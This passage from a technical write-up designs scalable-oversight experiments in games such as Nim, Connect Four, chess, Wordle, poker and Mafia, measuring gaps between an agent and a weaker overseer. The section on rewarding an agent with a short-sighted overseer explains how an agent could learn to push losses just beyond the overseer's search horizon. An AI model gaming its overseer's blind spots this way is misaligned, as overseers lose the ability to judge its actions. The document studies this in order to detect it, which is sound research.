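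Hex differs much more from these two games than they do from each other. A hundredfold advantage in compute adds 1,020 Elo in Hex and only 440 in Connect Four. To create a gap of 400 Elo, the agent needs about six times the overseer's compute in Hex and 66 times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the cause may be the type of game, or the network design, since they varied only the width of their networks and Jones also varied the depth. An experimenter therefore has to measure how Elo changes with compute for the particular game and training method, rather than rely on a figure from another study.

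Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. The weakest Connect Four agent was almost 1,200 Elo below perfect play, which corresponds to about one win in 1,000 games, and several agents never beat the solver. Neumann and Gros therefore built a ladder of opponents from the solver, which scores every legal move. They added varying amounts of randomness to its choice of move, which produced players at every level from random to perfect. Ratings based on this ladder gave almost the same slope for network size.

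Such a ladder could also supply overseers of any strength in a solved game, without training. But these overseers evaluate positions perfectly and make mistakes at random, whereas a weak trained player misjudges particular kinds of position. An agent could exploit those misjudgments to mislead the trained player, but it couldn't exploit random mistakes in the same way.

A bigger network does not always make a stronger agent. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same amount of computing per move, larger networks could do less search, and past a certain size they no longer brought the usual improvement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) later reported a more serious failure in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Agents improved steadily with network size up to a point, then got worse. The peak was not perfect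 play, since Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger.

Neumann and Gros link the reversal to the shape of the game tree. In Connect Four and Pentago, the number of possible positions keeps growing as pieces fill the board. In checkers and Oware, captures empty the board, and many games therefore pass through the same few simple endings, which become some of the most common positions in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted late positions better than smaller networks did, but predicted openings worse. During training, the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them.

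The proposed cause is still a hypothesis. Removing the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. In an oversight experiment, an experimenter who makes the agent by enlarging the overseer's network could end up with an agent weaker than its overseer.

### Nim with five, six and seven heaps

In Nim, a small increase in size can stop learning almost completely. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then added a heap of 11 and another of 13. They increased search with the number of heaps so that any failure was less likely to be due to too little search.

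| Heaps | Positions | Opening moves | Average length with random moves | Network's accuracy on who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | About 10 plies | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | About 13 plies | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | About 16 plies | About 50% |

The accuracy figures should be compared with the score a network would get by calling every position a win. With five heaps, 3,456 of the 3,840 positions are wins for the player to move, so this baseline would also score 90%. With seven heaps, it would score about 94% on a uniform sample. The top accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and the decline is steeper relative to the baseline than in the raw figures.

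The choice of moves is more informative. The five-heap network picked a winning move far more often than chance, while the seven-heap network did hardly better than chance, and its rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. From the seven-heap starting position, Zhou and Riis ran a search of more than four million simulations, over six times the number of positions in the game. It still gave only about 1% of its preference to each winning move. (They list taking seven counters from the heap of nine among the three winning moves, but the nim-sum shows that the correct number is three.)

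Connect Four has about seven million times as many positions as seven-heap Nim, yet fairly small AlphaZero networks came within ten Elo points of perfect play at Connect Four. The number of positions alone therefore cannot explain the failure at Nim.

Zhou and Riis attribute the network's difficulty with Nim to the nim-sum rule, under which changing a single digit can reverse the result. They ran two further experiments with five heaps to support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the neural network with lookup tables and changed nothing else. The program chose the best move about twice as often, so training by self-play was not the main obstacle. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes the need for the nim-sum. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to save moves for later, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

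That second comparison keeps the counters and the board fixed, but the rule is not the only thing that changes. One player now has 15 opening moves and the other 10, instead of 25 each. Games between good players also become longer. If each side takes one counter at a time and the player with more counters starts, the game lasts 21 plies. The longer game was still far easier to learn, so length is unlikely to explain the original failure.

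A network can represent the nim-sum, at least on a small board. Garrido Merchán set a network's weights directly from the nim-sum rule, and the network was correct in all 512 positions of a game with three heaps of up to seven counters. Networks have difficulty discovering the rule from play.

Showing the player one earlier position can make the task much easier, according to *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024). In the 1-3-5-7 game, for example, a player who sees the heap of 7 drop to 3 knows that only the binary fours digit has changed, and can answer by changing that digit in the heap of 5 without recalculating the whole board. The shortcut works only if the earlier nim-sum was zero. The paper proves that a simple kind of network can represent this comparison, but training may not find it.

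An experimenter could use these results to create a knowledge gap between agent and overseer. An agent that has the nim-sum rule plays perfectly with any number of heaps, while an overseer that learned from self-play goes from useful on five heaps to nearly useless on seven. However, the change is abrupt, and six heaps is the only step in between.

Nim also shows why a rating may not describe the capability gap on the positions an overseer has to judge. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. With one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two, a move an agent can soon memorise. In later positions, who wins depends on whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, which the agent may never have learned to work out.

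The Connect Four networks had a milder version of this problem. Neumann and Gros found that the networks' errors grew as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions tended to come late in the game and be quick for an ordinary search program to solve. An overseer with a little search might therefore judge some unusual endings better than a highly rated agent. If an experiment uses positions that rarely come up in play, the experimenter should measure the overseer and the agent on those positions instead of relying on their ratings from full games.

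### Changing one property of a board at a time

A larger board changes several things at once. Going from 5×5 to 9×9 Hex raises both the number of opening moves and the maximum length of a game from 25 to 81. The number of ways to leave each cell empty or fill it with a black or white stone rises from about 10^12 to 4 × 10^38. The shortest winning chain grows from five stones to nine, so a player has to see how stones work together across a greater distance. If the overseer does worse on the larger board, that result alone does not show which change caused it.

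The counting game shows the problem clearly. The last column gives the game's length when the first player follows the winning rule.

| Steps allowed | Target | Usual number of legal moves | Totals from 0 to target | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 4 | 22 | 9 plies |
| 1 to 9 | 41 | 9 | 42 | 9 plies |
| 1 to 4 | 41 | 4 | 42 | 17 plies |

Any two of these versions differ in at least two properties. An experimenter who changes the number of steps in this way can match either the length of the games or the number of totals, but not both.

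An experimenter could raise the branching factor of Connect Four without changing the positions, their values or the length of the game by providing two buttons for each column that drop the same disc. This would double the number of legal moves from 7 to 14. A simple program that can examine a million positions could search about seven plies ahead in the ordinary game and about five with duplicate buttons. A program that detects repeated positions would lose very little depth, and a person would notice the duplication at once. The method therefore measures how much extra branches reduce the depth of a naive search. To test how well players ignore bad options, the experimenter would need to add distinct moves and then solve the new game.

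The experimenter can vary the length of a game without changing its rules by choosing starting positions from an endgame tablebase. Two chess endings with the same pieces and the same number of legal moves may be five and 25 moves from mate. Matched pairs like this vary the distance to the win while keeping the rest of the game constant. Longer wins may still differ in kind, for example by requiring more quiet moves, so a large sample is better than a few examples.

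Irrelevant markings enlarge the state space without adding choices. Suppose each Connect Four disc is light or dark, and the experimenter sets the order of shades at random before the game. The shades have no effect on who wins, but an arrangement of 20 discs can now appear in up to 2^20 versions, or about a million. A program that calculates from the rules can ignore the shades. A program that learned from examples has to discover that they don't matter, and one that memorises whole positions has up to a million times as many to store.

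To vary the distance between interacting pieces, an experimenter could compare a single 9×9 Hex board with nine separate 3×3 boards. In both versions, players may place a stone on any empty cell, and play continues until all 81 cells are full. The large board keeps the usual winning rule, and on the small boards the winner is the player who connects on at least five of the nine.

Playing on to the end doesn't change the result of ordinary Hex, because a completed chain permanently blocks the opponent. The two versions therefore have the same legal moves at every turn, the same length and the same possible arrangements of stones. They differ only in how far apart stones can be and still belong to one chain. The small boards still affect each other, since a player who answers on one gives up a turn on the others.

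Each version needs its own answer key, and both have too many positions for a complete table. A practical experiment would start from nearly full boards, which a program can solve as they come up.

### Vocabulary in word games

In a word game, the vocabulary is the equivalent of the board. Adding words that both the overseer and the agent know gives them more options to search, while adding words that only the agent knows creates a knowledge gap. The two changes can produce similar results, but the overseer needs a different kind of help with each.

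Wordle makes it unusually easy to vary branching factor, hidden information and game length separately. The player has six attempts to find a hidden five-letter word, and after each guess learns which letters are correct, which are in the wrong place and which are absent. The list of permitted guesses is longer than the list of possible answers. Adding words only to the guess list increases the branching factor but leaves the number of possible answers unchanged. That number can be raised at a fixed branching factor by letting more of the permitted guesses be answers. The limit on attempts controls the game's length.

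Suppose three attempts remain and the possible answers are BATCH, CATCH, HATCH, LATCH, MATCH, PATCH and WATCH. If the player tries them one by one, each wrong guess rules out only itself, and the chance of success is 3/7, or 43%. Guessing BLIMP first raises the chance to 6/7, or 86%, although BLIMP cannot be the answer. The feedback identifies the word if it begins with B, L, M or P. Otherwise, three candidates and two attempts remain.

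Now suppose BLIMP is the only useful word of this kind in the guess list, and both players know the whole list. The agent checks every word, so it always finds BLIMP. The overseer has time to check only 100 words, chosen at random, and guesses a possible answer if BLIMP is not among them. With 200 words in the list, the overseer finds BLIMP half the time and solves the puzzle 64% of the time, 21 percentage points below the agent's rate. With 10,000 words, it nearly always misses BLIMP, and the gap is about 42 points. The longer shared list widens the gap, but the overseer could close it with more time.

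If only the agent knows the word BLIMP, the gap is 43 points however long the list is, and extra time does not help the overseer. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart by changing how much the overseer is allowed to search.

In Wordle, an overseer who doesn't know what BLIMP means can still check from its letters whether it is a useful guess once the agent suggests it. The gap between overseer and agent in finding good guesses therefore largely disappears when the overseer only has to judge them.

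Codenames is different because its clues depend on meaning. A clue-giver who knows which of the 25 words on the table belong to the team gives a one-word clue and a number, and the teammates try to pick the right words. A clue-giver might say "corvid, two" for CROW and RAVEN. An overseer who doesn't know the word "corvid" cannot tell from its spelling whether the clue also fits JAY. If the agent explains the word, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the explanation.

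Doubling the size of the clue list doubles the clue-giver's options, but the teammates still choose among the same 25 words. An overseer therefore faces more branching only if it has to compare possible clues rather than just act on the agent's clue.

In Codenames, guesses can be checked against the clue-giver's card, which shows which words belong to the team. Clues have no such answer key, because a good clue for one teammate may confuse another. The experimenter can create one by choosing a fixed program as the teammate, running every combination of clue and number through it, and recording which words it picks. With 10,000 permitted clues and numbers from one to nine, this takes 90,000 trials per board. The resulting key is exact for that program but may be wrong for other teammates.

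Invented words control the knowledge gap better than rare real words do, because rare words differ from common ones in other ways and the experimenter cannot be sure who knows them. The experimenter writes a glossary and teaches all of it to the agent and a different random part to each overseer, so that no word is unknown to every overseer.

The gap then depends on both how many invented words a claim contains and how many the overseer lacks. If the overseer lacks a fifth of the glossary, it will know a randomly chosen word 80% of the time, but all three invented words in a longer claim only about 51% of the time. A fair comparison of different glossary sizes would need claims with the same number of invented words.

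## Limiting how far the overseer can look ahead

Limiting an overseer's search creates a capability gap while leaving the board, the legal moves and the answer key unchanged.

### How a depth-limited search reaches a verdict

A depth-limited search generates every line of play up to a fixed number of plies. It then scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates who is ahead without looking further. It treats these scores as exact results and passes them back to the starting position by backward induction. This procedure is usually called minimax, because one player tries to maximise the score and the other to minimise it.

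In the tic-tac-toe position where X has opened on square 1 and O has replied on 2, an overseer looking two plies ahead has 42 positions to score, because X has seven moves and O has six replies to each. The score here is the number of lines still open to X minus the number still open to O. If X takes the centre, O's best reply leaves three lines for X and two for O, so the centre scores +1. Square 4 scores −1, because O can reply in the centre and leave three lines for X and four for O. The other five moves score 0.

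The overseer therefore recommends the centre, which does win, though the overseer would have to look five plies ahead to know that. It ranks square 4 last, although that move wins too. If O answers 4 by taking the centre, X can immediately complete the left column, so O has to block on 7 instead. The overseer would have seen this by looking a third ply ahead.

### Plies, positions and seconds

A limit in plies is harder to interpret for strong engines, because they don't search every line to that depth. Stockfish searches promising lines beyond its reported depth and unpromising ones less deeply, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains, so a reported depth of 20 doesn't mean that it considered every sequence of 20 plies. The amount of search needed to reach a given depth also differs between versions. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 9 examined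 27,933 positions to reach depth 10 from the start of the game, while Stockfish 17 examined 3,634.

The experimenter can instead limit the number of positions searched, which fixes the amount of work and lets the depth vary. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, prefers this to a time limit because a faster computer then finishes sooner instead of searching more, and other programs running on the machine don't change how much it searches. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move for similar reasons. It also reports that at Stockfish's lowest skill settings, cutting the time per move by a factor of 100 barely changed the win rate. A second limit may therefore have almost no effect on an overseer that the experimenter has already weakened in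 another way.

A time limit most closely resembles the constraint on a human reviewer, but it is the hardest limit to reproduce. It can also weaken an overseer that has to compare several moves rather than find one. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo when it had to work out its two best moves in the time it normally spent on one, and 235 Elo when it had to work out five. In games at a fixed depth of 18, working out five moves raised the engine's rating by 64 Elo, presumably because the extra work didn't reduce the search depth. Whether comparing moves weakens or strengthens an overseer can therefore depend on the kind of limit.

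### How many plies more computation buys

In a game with branching factor *b*, a full search of *N* positions reaches about log *N* / log *b* plies, so multiplying *N* by 1,000 adds log 1,000 / log *b* plies.

| Game | Moves per position | Extra plies, no pruning | Extra plies, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 7 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Chess | 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Go | 250 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

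The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 200 moves for Go instead of 250, which would raise the unpruned gain only to 1.3 plies.

The last column assumes alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the verdict. Suppose the program in the tic-tac-toe example scores the centre first, at +1. When it then tries square 4 and finds a reply that scores −1, it can drop that move, because O's other replies could only lower the score. If it always examines the best moves first, it needs to score only 12 of the 42 positions. In larger games, ideal ordering reduces the work from about *b*^*d* to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), which roughly doubles the depth the program can search with a given allowance. Poor ordering reduces the work by less but does not change the verdict.

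Other kinds of pruning can change the verdict because they discard lines that merely look bad. *Learning to Play* describes early Go programs that generated a few plausible moves and searched only those, because a full search was infeasible. Stockfish combines many such shortcuts. In the *Useful data* figures, Stockfish 17 searched about 1,000 times more positions to reach depth 26 than to reach depth 10. It gained 16 reported plies from that increase, while a full search would have gained two. Those figures come from a single search of the starting position, and a reported ply covers far less than a full one. If the experimenter needs to state exactly what the overseer cannot find, a plain alpha-beta search is a better choice than a strong engine.

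### What an extra ply is worth

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports from several experiments that a chess program scores roughly 80% against an otherwise identical opponent that searches one ply less, an advantage of about 240 Elo. In Othello and checkers, each further ply brought a smaller benefit than the one before.

Confirming the same pattern in chess took many more games. *A New Self-Play Experiment* (Heinz, 2000) reports 17,150 games between copies of the program Fritz 6, mostly in seven matches where one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. Depths ranged from 5 to 12 plies, with at least 1,050 games per match. The benefit of the extra ply declined with depth, at 95% confidence. As depth increased, the deeper-searching copy won less often and drew more, while its loss rate stayed about the same. Part of the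 decline in rating gain therefore comes from draws, as the shallower copy becomes good enough to avoid losing.

How much an extra ply helps also depends on the evaluation function. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns varied with the quality of the evaluation and with how far ahead one side was. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) tested an extreme case, in which a chess program had no chess knowledge and scored each unfinished position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Searching six plies scored only 66% against searching two, a gain of about 29 Elo per ply. With an evaluation this poor, an overseer gains little from looking further ahead unless it can reach the end of the game.

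Braun measured a wider range and limited the search by number of positions rather than by plies. The player is an AlphaZero-style chess network, and each rating comes from 100 games against Stockfish 13.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. At the two largest budgets, Braun also let the program explore several lines at once, which can weaken its choices and may explain part of the decline. Jones found a similar levelling off in Hex, where strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased.

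A tenfold cut in search therefore creates a much larger gap at the bottom of this range than at the top. Reducing the overseer from 1,000 searches to 100 lowers its rating by 469 Elo, while reducing it from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers its rating by 137.

More search doesn't always make up for a weaker network. Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached a rating of 2,873, slightly below the full network's rating with 1,000 searches. If the overseer used the small network and the agent used the full one, the overseer could therefore still be slightly weaker with 100 times as much search.

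### Losses beyond the horizon

If a search limit stops the search one ply before a loss, the evaluation function scores the position as if nothing were wrong. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the horizon effect and traced it to how the evaluation interacts with the rule for stopping the search.

Lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* give the example of a program that searches seven plies and has a knight trapped in a corner. A knight is worth three points and a pawn one, and the opponent can capture the knight on the sixth ply, so every ordinary line scores −3. But if the program first offers a pawn elsewhere and the opponent takes it, the knight's capture is delayed to the eighth ply, beyond the search's reach. The search scores this line −1 and chooses it. The program then loses the knight as well, for a total of −4.

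A program may repeatedly give up material to push a loss it cannot prevent past its search limit. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* describes how early programs could give away a lot of material this way, piece by piece. Chess programs now usually search past the limit while captures are pending, which removes the simplest cases, but threats that take several quiet moves can still fall outside the search.

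A stronger player who knows the opponent's search horizon can exploit it. In an endgame in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, White could take a black knight but instead makes an apparently pointless king move. The computer then finds that White can attack and capture the knight, and gives up a pawn to push the capture beyond its horizon. White needed that pawn gone to save the game. The king move would have wasted a turn against an opponent that searched further ahead.

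### Rewarding an agent with a short-sighted overseer

Suppose the overseer's score is an agent's training reward. In the knight example, the agent receives −3 for accepting the loss and −1 for the pawn sacrifice, so training makes the sacrifice more likely. The agent can learn to make the sacrifice by trial and error, without understanding why it scores well. But an agent that searches further than the overseer can find such moves more efficiently, by looking for lines where the damage comes just after the overseer's search ends.

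The agent's incentive to delay a loss depends on how the experimenter turns scores into rewards. If the agent's reward for each move is the overseer's score and later rewards are ignored, the agent always benefits from delaying a loss. If each reward is the change in the overseer's score since the previous move, and later rewards count in full, the rewards add up to the final score, so the agent is penalized for losing both the pawn and the knight. Many training methods give later rewards less weight, which restores some of the benefit of delay.

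There seems to be no published experiment that trains an agent on a depth-limited game evaluator's evaluations and then checks its moves against exact values. An accident in Braun's project comes closest. An earlier version saved computation by searching late positions only shallowly. When a game ran too long, the program stopped it and used the estimate from the last shallow search as the result. The network learned from these unreliable results and became worse at finishing won games, so more games ran too long. At the worst stage, 27–32% of games reached the length limit, and more than a third of new training positions carried an estimated result.

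Braun then ran a full search wherever a game stopped and restored the endgame positions excluded earlier. The network recovered, though other settings changed at the same time. The evaluator's mistakes had reinforced themselves through the training data, but the network had not learned to exploit them, so the exploitation argument still rests mainly on theory and on examples like the king move.

Connect Four would allow a direct test of whether an agent exploits the overseer's search horizon. The experimenter could reward an agent with the scores of a four-ply overseer, then use the game's exact values to find the agent's losing moves and the number of plies each refutation takes. For comparison, the experimenter would pick at random among the moves that the overseer rates equally highly. Some of these would lose too, since the overseer searches only four plies ahead, but an agent that exploits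 the horizon would choose losing moves more often. The refutations of its losing moves should also cluster just beyond four plies, and training a second agent with a six-ply overseer should move that cluster two plies further out.

### When deeper search gives worse decisions

The horizon effect occasionally produces the right move for the wrong reason. In ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, a chess computer solved a difficult composed problem by sacrificing its knight, and it appeared to have found a checkmate eleven plies away. A reader moved the white king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had not found the mate. It chose the sacrifice only because that delayed an enemy pawn's promotion beyond its search horizon. After a night of calculation, it switched to a losing move.

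In some artificial games, more search makes decisions worse on average, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces the discovery to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl in the early 1980s. In the games they studied, the result at each final position is independent of its neighbours' results.

Errors can build up in such games. Suppose, for example, that every move in a position loses. The search will still call the position a win if the evaluation mistakes even one of them for a winning move. If the evaluation makes this mistake independently on 5% of losing moves, the chance that the search is wrong is about 10% with two moves and 83% with 35. In most real games, neighbouring positions resemble each other, so the evaluation tends to be right or wrong about them together and the errors build up more slowly.

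This fits a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, which Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise. Pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, little resemblance between neighbouring positions and an evaluation with few distinct scores. Nau and colleagues found it in some parts of chess and some variants of Kalah, a seed-sowing game, but it was not widespread in real games. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested another possible cause by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

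Nguyen and Ramanujan built games in which they could set how likely a move was to be a mistake. Every winning position has one move guaranteed to preserve the win, and the critical rate is the probability that each other move loses it. At a rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at 1 only the guaranteed move is safe. They tested UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search that explores promising moves most often and averages the results. They used 500 games for each combination of settings and increased the search from 10 to 100,000 iterations.

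With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the problem was clearest in games with many moves and when the search spread its visits widely, and at 0.5 it almost vanished. Ordinary minimax search had a similar problem at rates of about 0.7 and above. Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT can fail this way even if it is given the exact value of every position it visits. Deep in the tree, the proportion of winning positions is almost the same after a correct move as after a mistake, so a search that averages over too many of these positions cannot distinguish the correct move from the mistake.

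They estimate that 40–50% of sampled chess positions have a critical rate above 0.9, using deep Stockfish searches in place of exact values. Much of chess therefore falls in the range where their model predicts trouble from deeper search. Yet chess programs keep improving with more search, so the model must leave out something that helps them. One possible explanation is that chess evaluations become more reliable as a decisive event gets closer, which would fit Abramson's result.

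An experimenter therefore shouldn't assume that an overseer that searches deeper is better, especially with a crude evaluation or an invented game. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on more search, and this plot is easy to make with exact labels.

### Search traps in chess and Go

Branching factor and game length suggest that limiting search should weaken play more in Go than in chess, but they don't measure how suddenly a player can lose. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) say that a move leads into a level-*k* trap if the opponent can then force a win within *k* plies. A full search must look *k* + 1 plies ahead to detect the trap, one for the move itself and *k* for the winning line.

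Ramanujan and colleagues looked for traps in 200 chess games between grandmasters and 200 semi-random games, in which a program chose a random move a third of the time. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of the grandmaster positions contained a shallow trap, as did up to 15% of the semi-random ones. In Go, where players win by accumulating territory, they consider it highly unlikely that one move would end the game abruptly while another let it continue for dozens of moves. A chess overseer with a short search can therefore do well in most positions and fail completely in a few, while a Go overseer is more likely to fall behind gradually, even if the rating gap between overseer and agent is the same in both games.

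Traps also affect search methods differently. UCT identified level-3 traps but tended to miss those at level 5 and deeper, even when it examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. In one level-5 example, it valued its highest-rated move at −0.056 and the losing move at −0.066, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. Nearly 70% of its effort went to positions more than five plies deep, although the opponent's win was closer. In the 2012 experiments, UCT with a standard chess evaluation and 50,000 iterations was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. Letting an overseer and an agent examine the same number of positions therefore does not make them equally strong if they search in different ways. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* suggests comparing UCT and minimax on Mancala, a family of games that includes Kalah, because both methods play it well.

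Losing a piece or a strong position is much more common than falling into a forced mate. Ramanujan and colleagues checked 50 grandmaster games for soft traps, which cost a player a significant advantage rather than the game. In 52% of the games, they found at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches gave very different values for the best move. In one example, the player is in check and a two-ply search selects a king move into the corner, after which a pawn advance traps a rook. The eight-ply search selects a pawn move that avoids the problem.

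A two-ply player can sometimes find the right move in that position by playing the game out against itself from each candidate move. These playouts favoured the correct pawn move. In a typical grandmaster position, rankings based on playouts also agreed closely with those of the eight-ply search. A depth limit on each move therefore doesn't stop an overseer from finding deeper problems if it can play the position out against itself. To enforce the limit, the experimenter has to cap the total number of positions the overseer examines before giving its verdict.

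An experimenter can use traps to set the capability gap one position at a time. A six-ply search always finds a level-5 trap, while a four-ply search can detect it only if its evaluation happens to reflect the danger. In Connect Four or a solved chess ending, the experimenter can find such positions exactly and match them with others where the same kind of move is safe. To score well on both, an overseer would have to tell them apart rather than reject every risky-looking move.

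## Hiding part of the game from the overseer

An overseer whose search stops too early can often correct its verdict if it gets more time. More time helps much less when the overseer cannot see part of the position, because two positions that need different verdicts may look the same to it.

### Two deals that look the same

In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. There is a single round of betting, in which a bet is one chip. Suppose the first player holds the Queen, has checked (declined to bet) and now faces a bet. The overseer sees the betting and the first player's card, while the agent sees both cards and recommends calling (matching the bet). This advice is right if the opponent has the Jack, because calling wins two chips, but wrong if the opponent has the King, because calling loses two chips and folding loses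 only one.

Thinking still helps the overseer a little. With best play, the opponent bets here with every King but only a third of Jacks, so three-quarters of its bets are made with a King. If the agent recommends calling whatever the cards are, an overseer that works out these odds can reject the advice and be right 75% of the time. It can't do better, because it sees the same thing whether the opponent holds a King or a Jack.

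The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any task. If *o* is what the overseer sees and *v* is the correct verdict, the highest accuracy it can reach is

Σ P(*o*) × max P(*v* | *o*)

where the sum runs over every possible view and the maximum over the possible verdicts. For each view, the best overseer gives the verdict that is right most often and accepts the remaining errors. In the earlier tic-tac-toe example with O's reply hidden, seven of the eight replies lose, so if O chose at random, an overseer that always called the position lost for O would be right 87.5% of the time.

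*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies this limit to language models that judge text. It cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. It also notes that a model's general knowledge is a second, less reliable source of information. A game can remove that second source, because a model cannot learn from training which card a random deal produced.

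If the players lack information, the experimenter has to choose whether to judge a move by the full state of the game or by what the player knows. Calling against the King is a mistake given the actual cards, but calling and folding are equally good given only what the first player knows, since each loses one chip on average against the best betting. The experimenter can avoid this choice by using a game with perfect information, such as Connect Four, and hiding part of the board from the overseer alone. The game's exact values are then still the ground truth.

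### Choosing what to hide and how much

| What the overseer lacks | Example | How to adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | Poker | Show it neither, one or both of the players' cards |
| Squares | Phantom tic-tac-toe, Battleship | Change how many squares it can inspect |
| Roles | Mafia | Change how many players have a secret role, or how many roles it knows |
| Past moves | Goofspiel, a bidding game | Show it every bid, or only who won each round |
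| Facts known to the agent | Debate about an image | Change how many facts the agent may reveal |

In Nim, we can calculate exactly how much each hidden fact reduces the overseer's accuracy. In this example, the heaps start at 1, 3, 5 and 7 counters, and one heap is hidden from the overseer. The overseer knows the nim-sum rule and has to say whether the player to move is winning. Half the test positions are lost and half are won, drawn at random from all the positions of each type.

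| Covered heap | Sizes it could have | Different views | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 384 | 100% |
| Heap of 1 | 2 | 192 | 93% |
| Heap of 3 | 4 | 96 | 79% |
| Heap of 5 | 6 | 64 | 64% |
| Heap of 7 | 8 | 48 | 50% |

When the overseer can't see the heap of 1, it can often tell from the other heaps alone that the position is a win, because a single counter can only change the ones column. But when it can't see the heap of 7, exactly one of the eight possible sizes makes the position lost, whatever the other heaps contain. The visible heaps then give no information about who is winning, and even a perfect Nim player does no better than chance.

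### What a count of information sets measures

Researchers often describe the size of a hidden-information game by its number of information sets, the groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) count these sets exactly for 18 small games by going through each complete game tree.

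| Game | Information sets | If players see only who won each round |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 114 | 90 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 6,056 | 3,608 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 347,810 | 236,450 |

Leduc poker has six cards, two rounds of betting and a shared card that appears between the rounds. In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered from 1 to *n* and uses them to bid for prize cards, which appear one at a time. Both players bid at the same time, the higher bid wins the prize, and the player with the larger prize total wins the game.

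These games cover a convenient range of sizes, and all are small enough to solve exactly. But the number of information sets is a poor measure of how much the hidden information matters. In ordinary Goofspiel, players see each other's bids after every round, so a player lacks only the opponent's current bid. Most of the 347,810 information sets differ in their visible history. As the last column of the table shows, the game has fewer information sets when players learn only who won each round. They know less, but more histories look the same to them.

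The number of information sets has the same weakness as a measure of hidden information in Liar's Dice. Each player rolls one die in secret, and the players take turns making increasingly high claims about both dice until one of them challenges. With *d* faces there are 2*d* possible claims and *d* × 2^(2*d*) information sets. This gives 1,024 information sets for four faces and 24,576 for six, which matches the counts by Li and colleagues. Going from four faces to six multiplies the count by 24, but the hidden die's possible values increase only by a factor of 1.5. The rest of the growth comes from claims that everyone hears.

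Irrelevant markings inflate the number of information sets just as they inflate the state space. If each player privately receives a token in one of two colours, the number of information sets doubles, but the overseer loses no information it needs. A better measure is the difference between the accuracy ceiling for the overseer's view and the ceiling for the full position. In the Nim example, this difference rises from 7 to 50 percentage points, while the number of different views falls.

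### Hidden roles in Mafia

In the party game Mafia, the hidden information is which side each player is on. A few players belong to the mafia and know who the other members are. The rest, the citizens, know only their own role. Each day, everyone votes to eliminate one player, whose role then becomes public. Each night, the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they remove every mafia member, and the mafia wins if it removes every citizen.

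Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, worked out how many hidden players balance the game. They begin by showing that the citizens can do no better than eliminate someone at random. To do so, everyone announces a random number at the same moment, and the sum decides who goes. No cleverer plan can beat this, because mafia members can always imitate citizens until they have a majority. If *R* players remain and *M* of them are mafia, the mafia's chance of winning is therefore

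w(*R*, *M*) = ((*R* − *M*)/*R*) × w(*R* − 2, *M*) + (*M*/*R*) × w(*R* − 2, *M* − 1)

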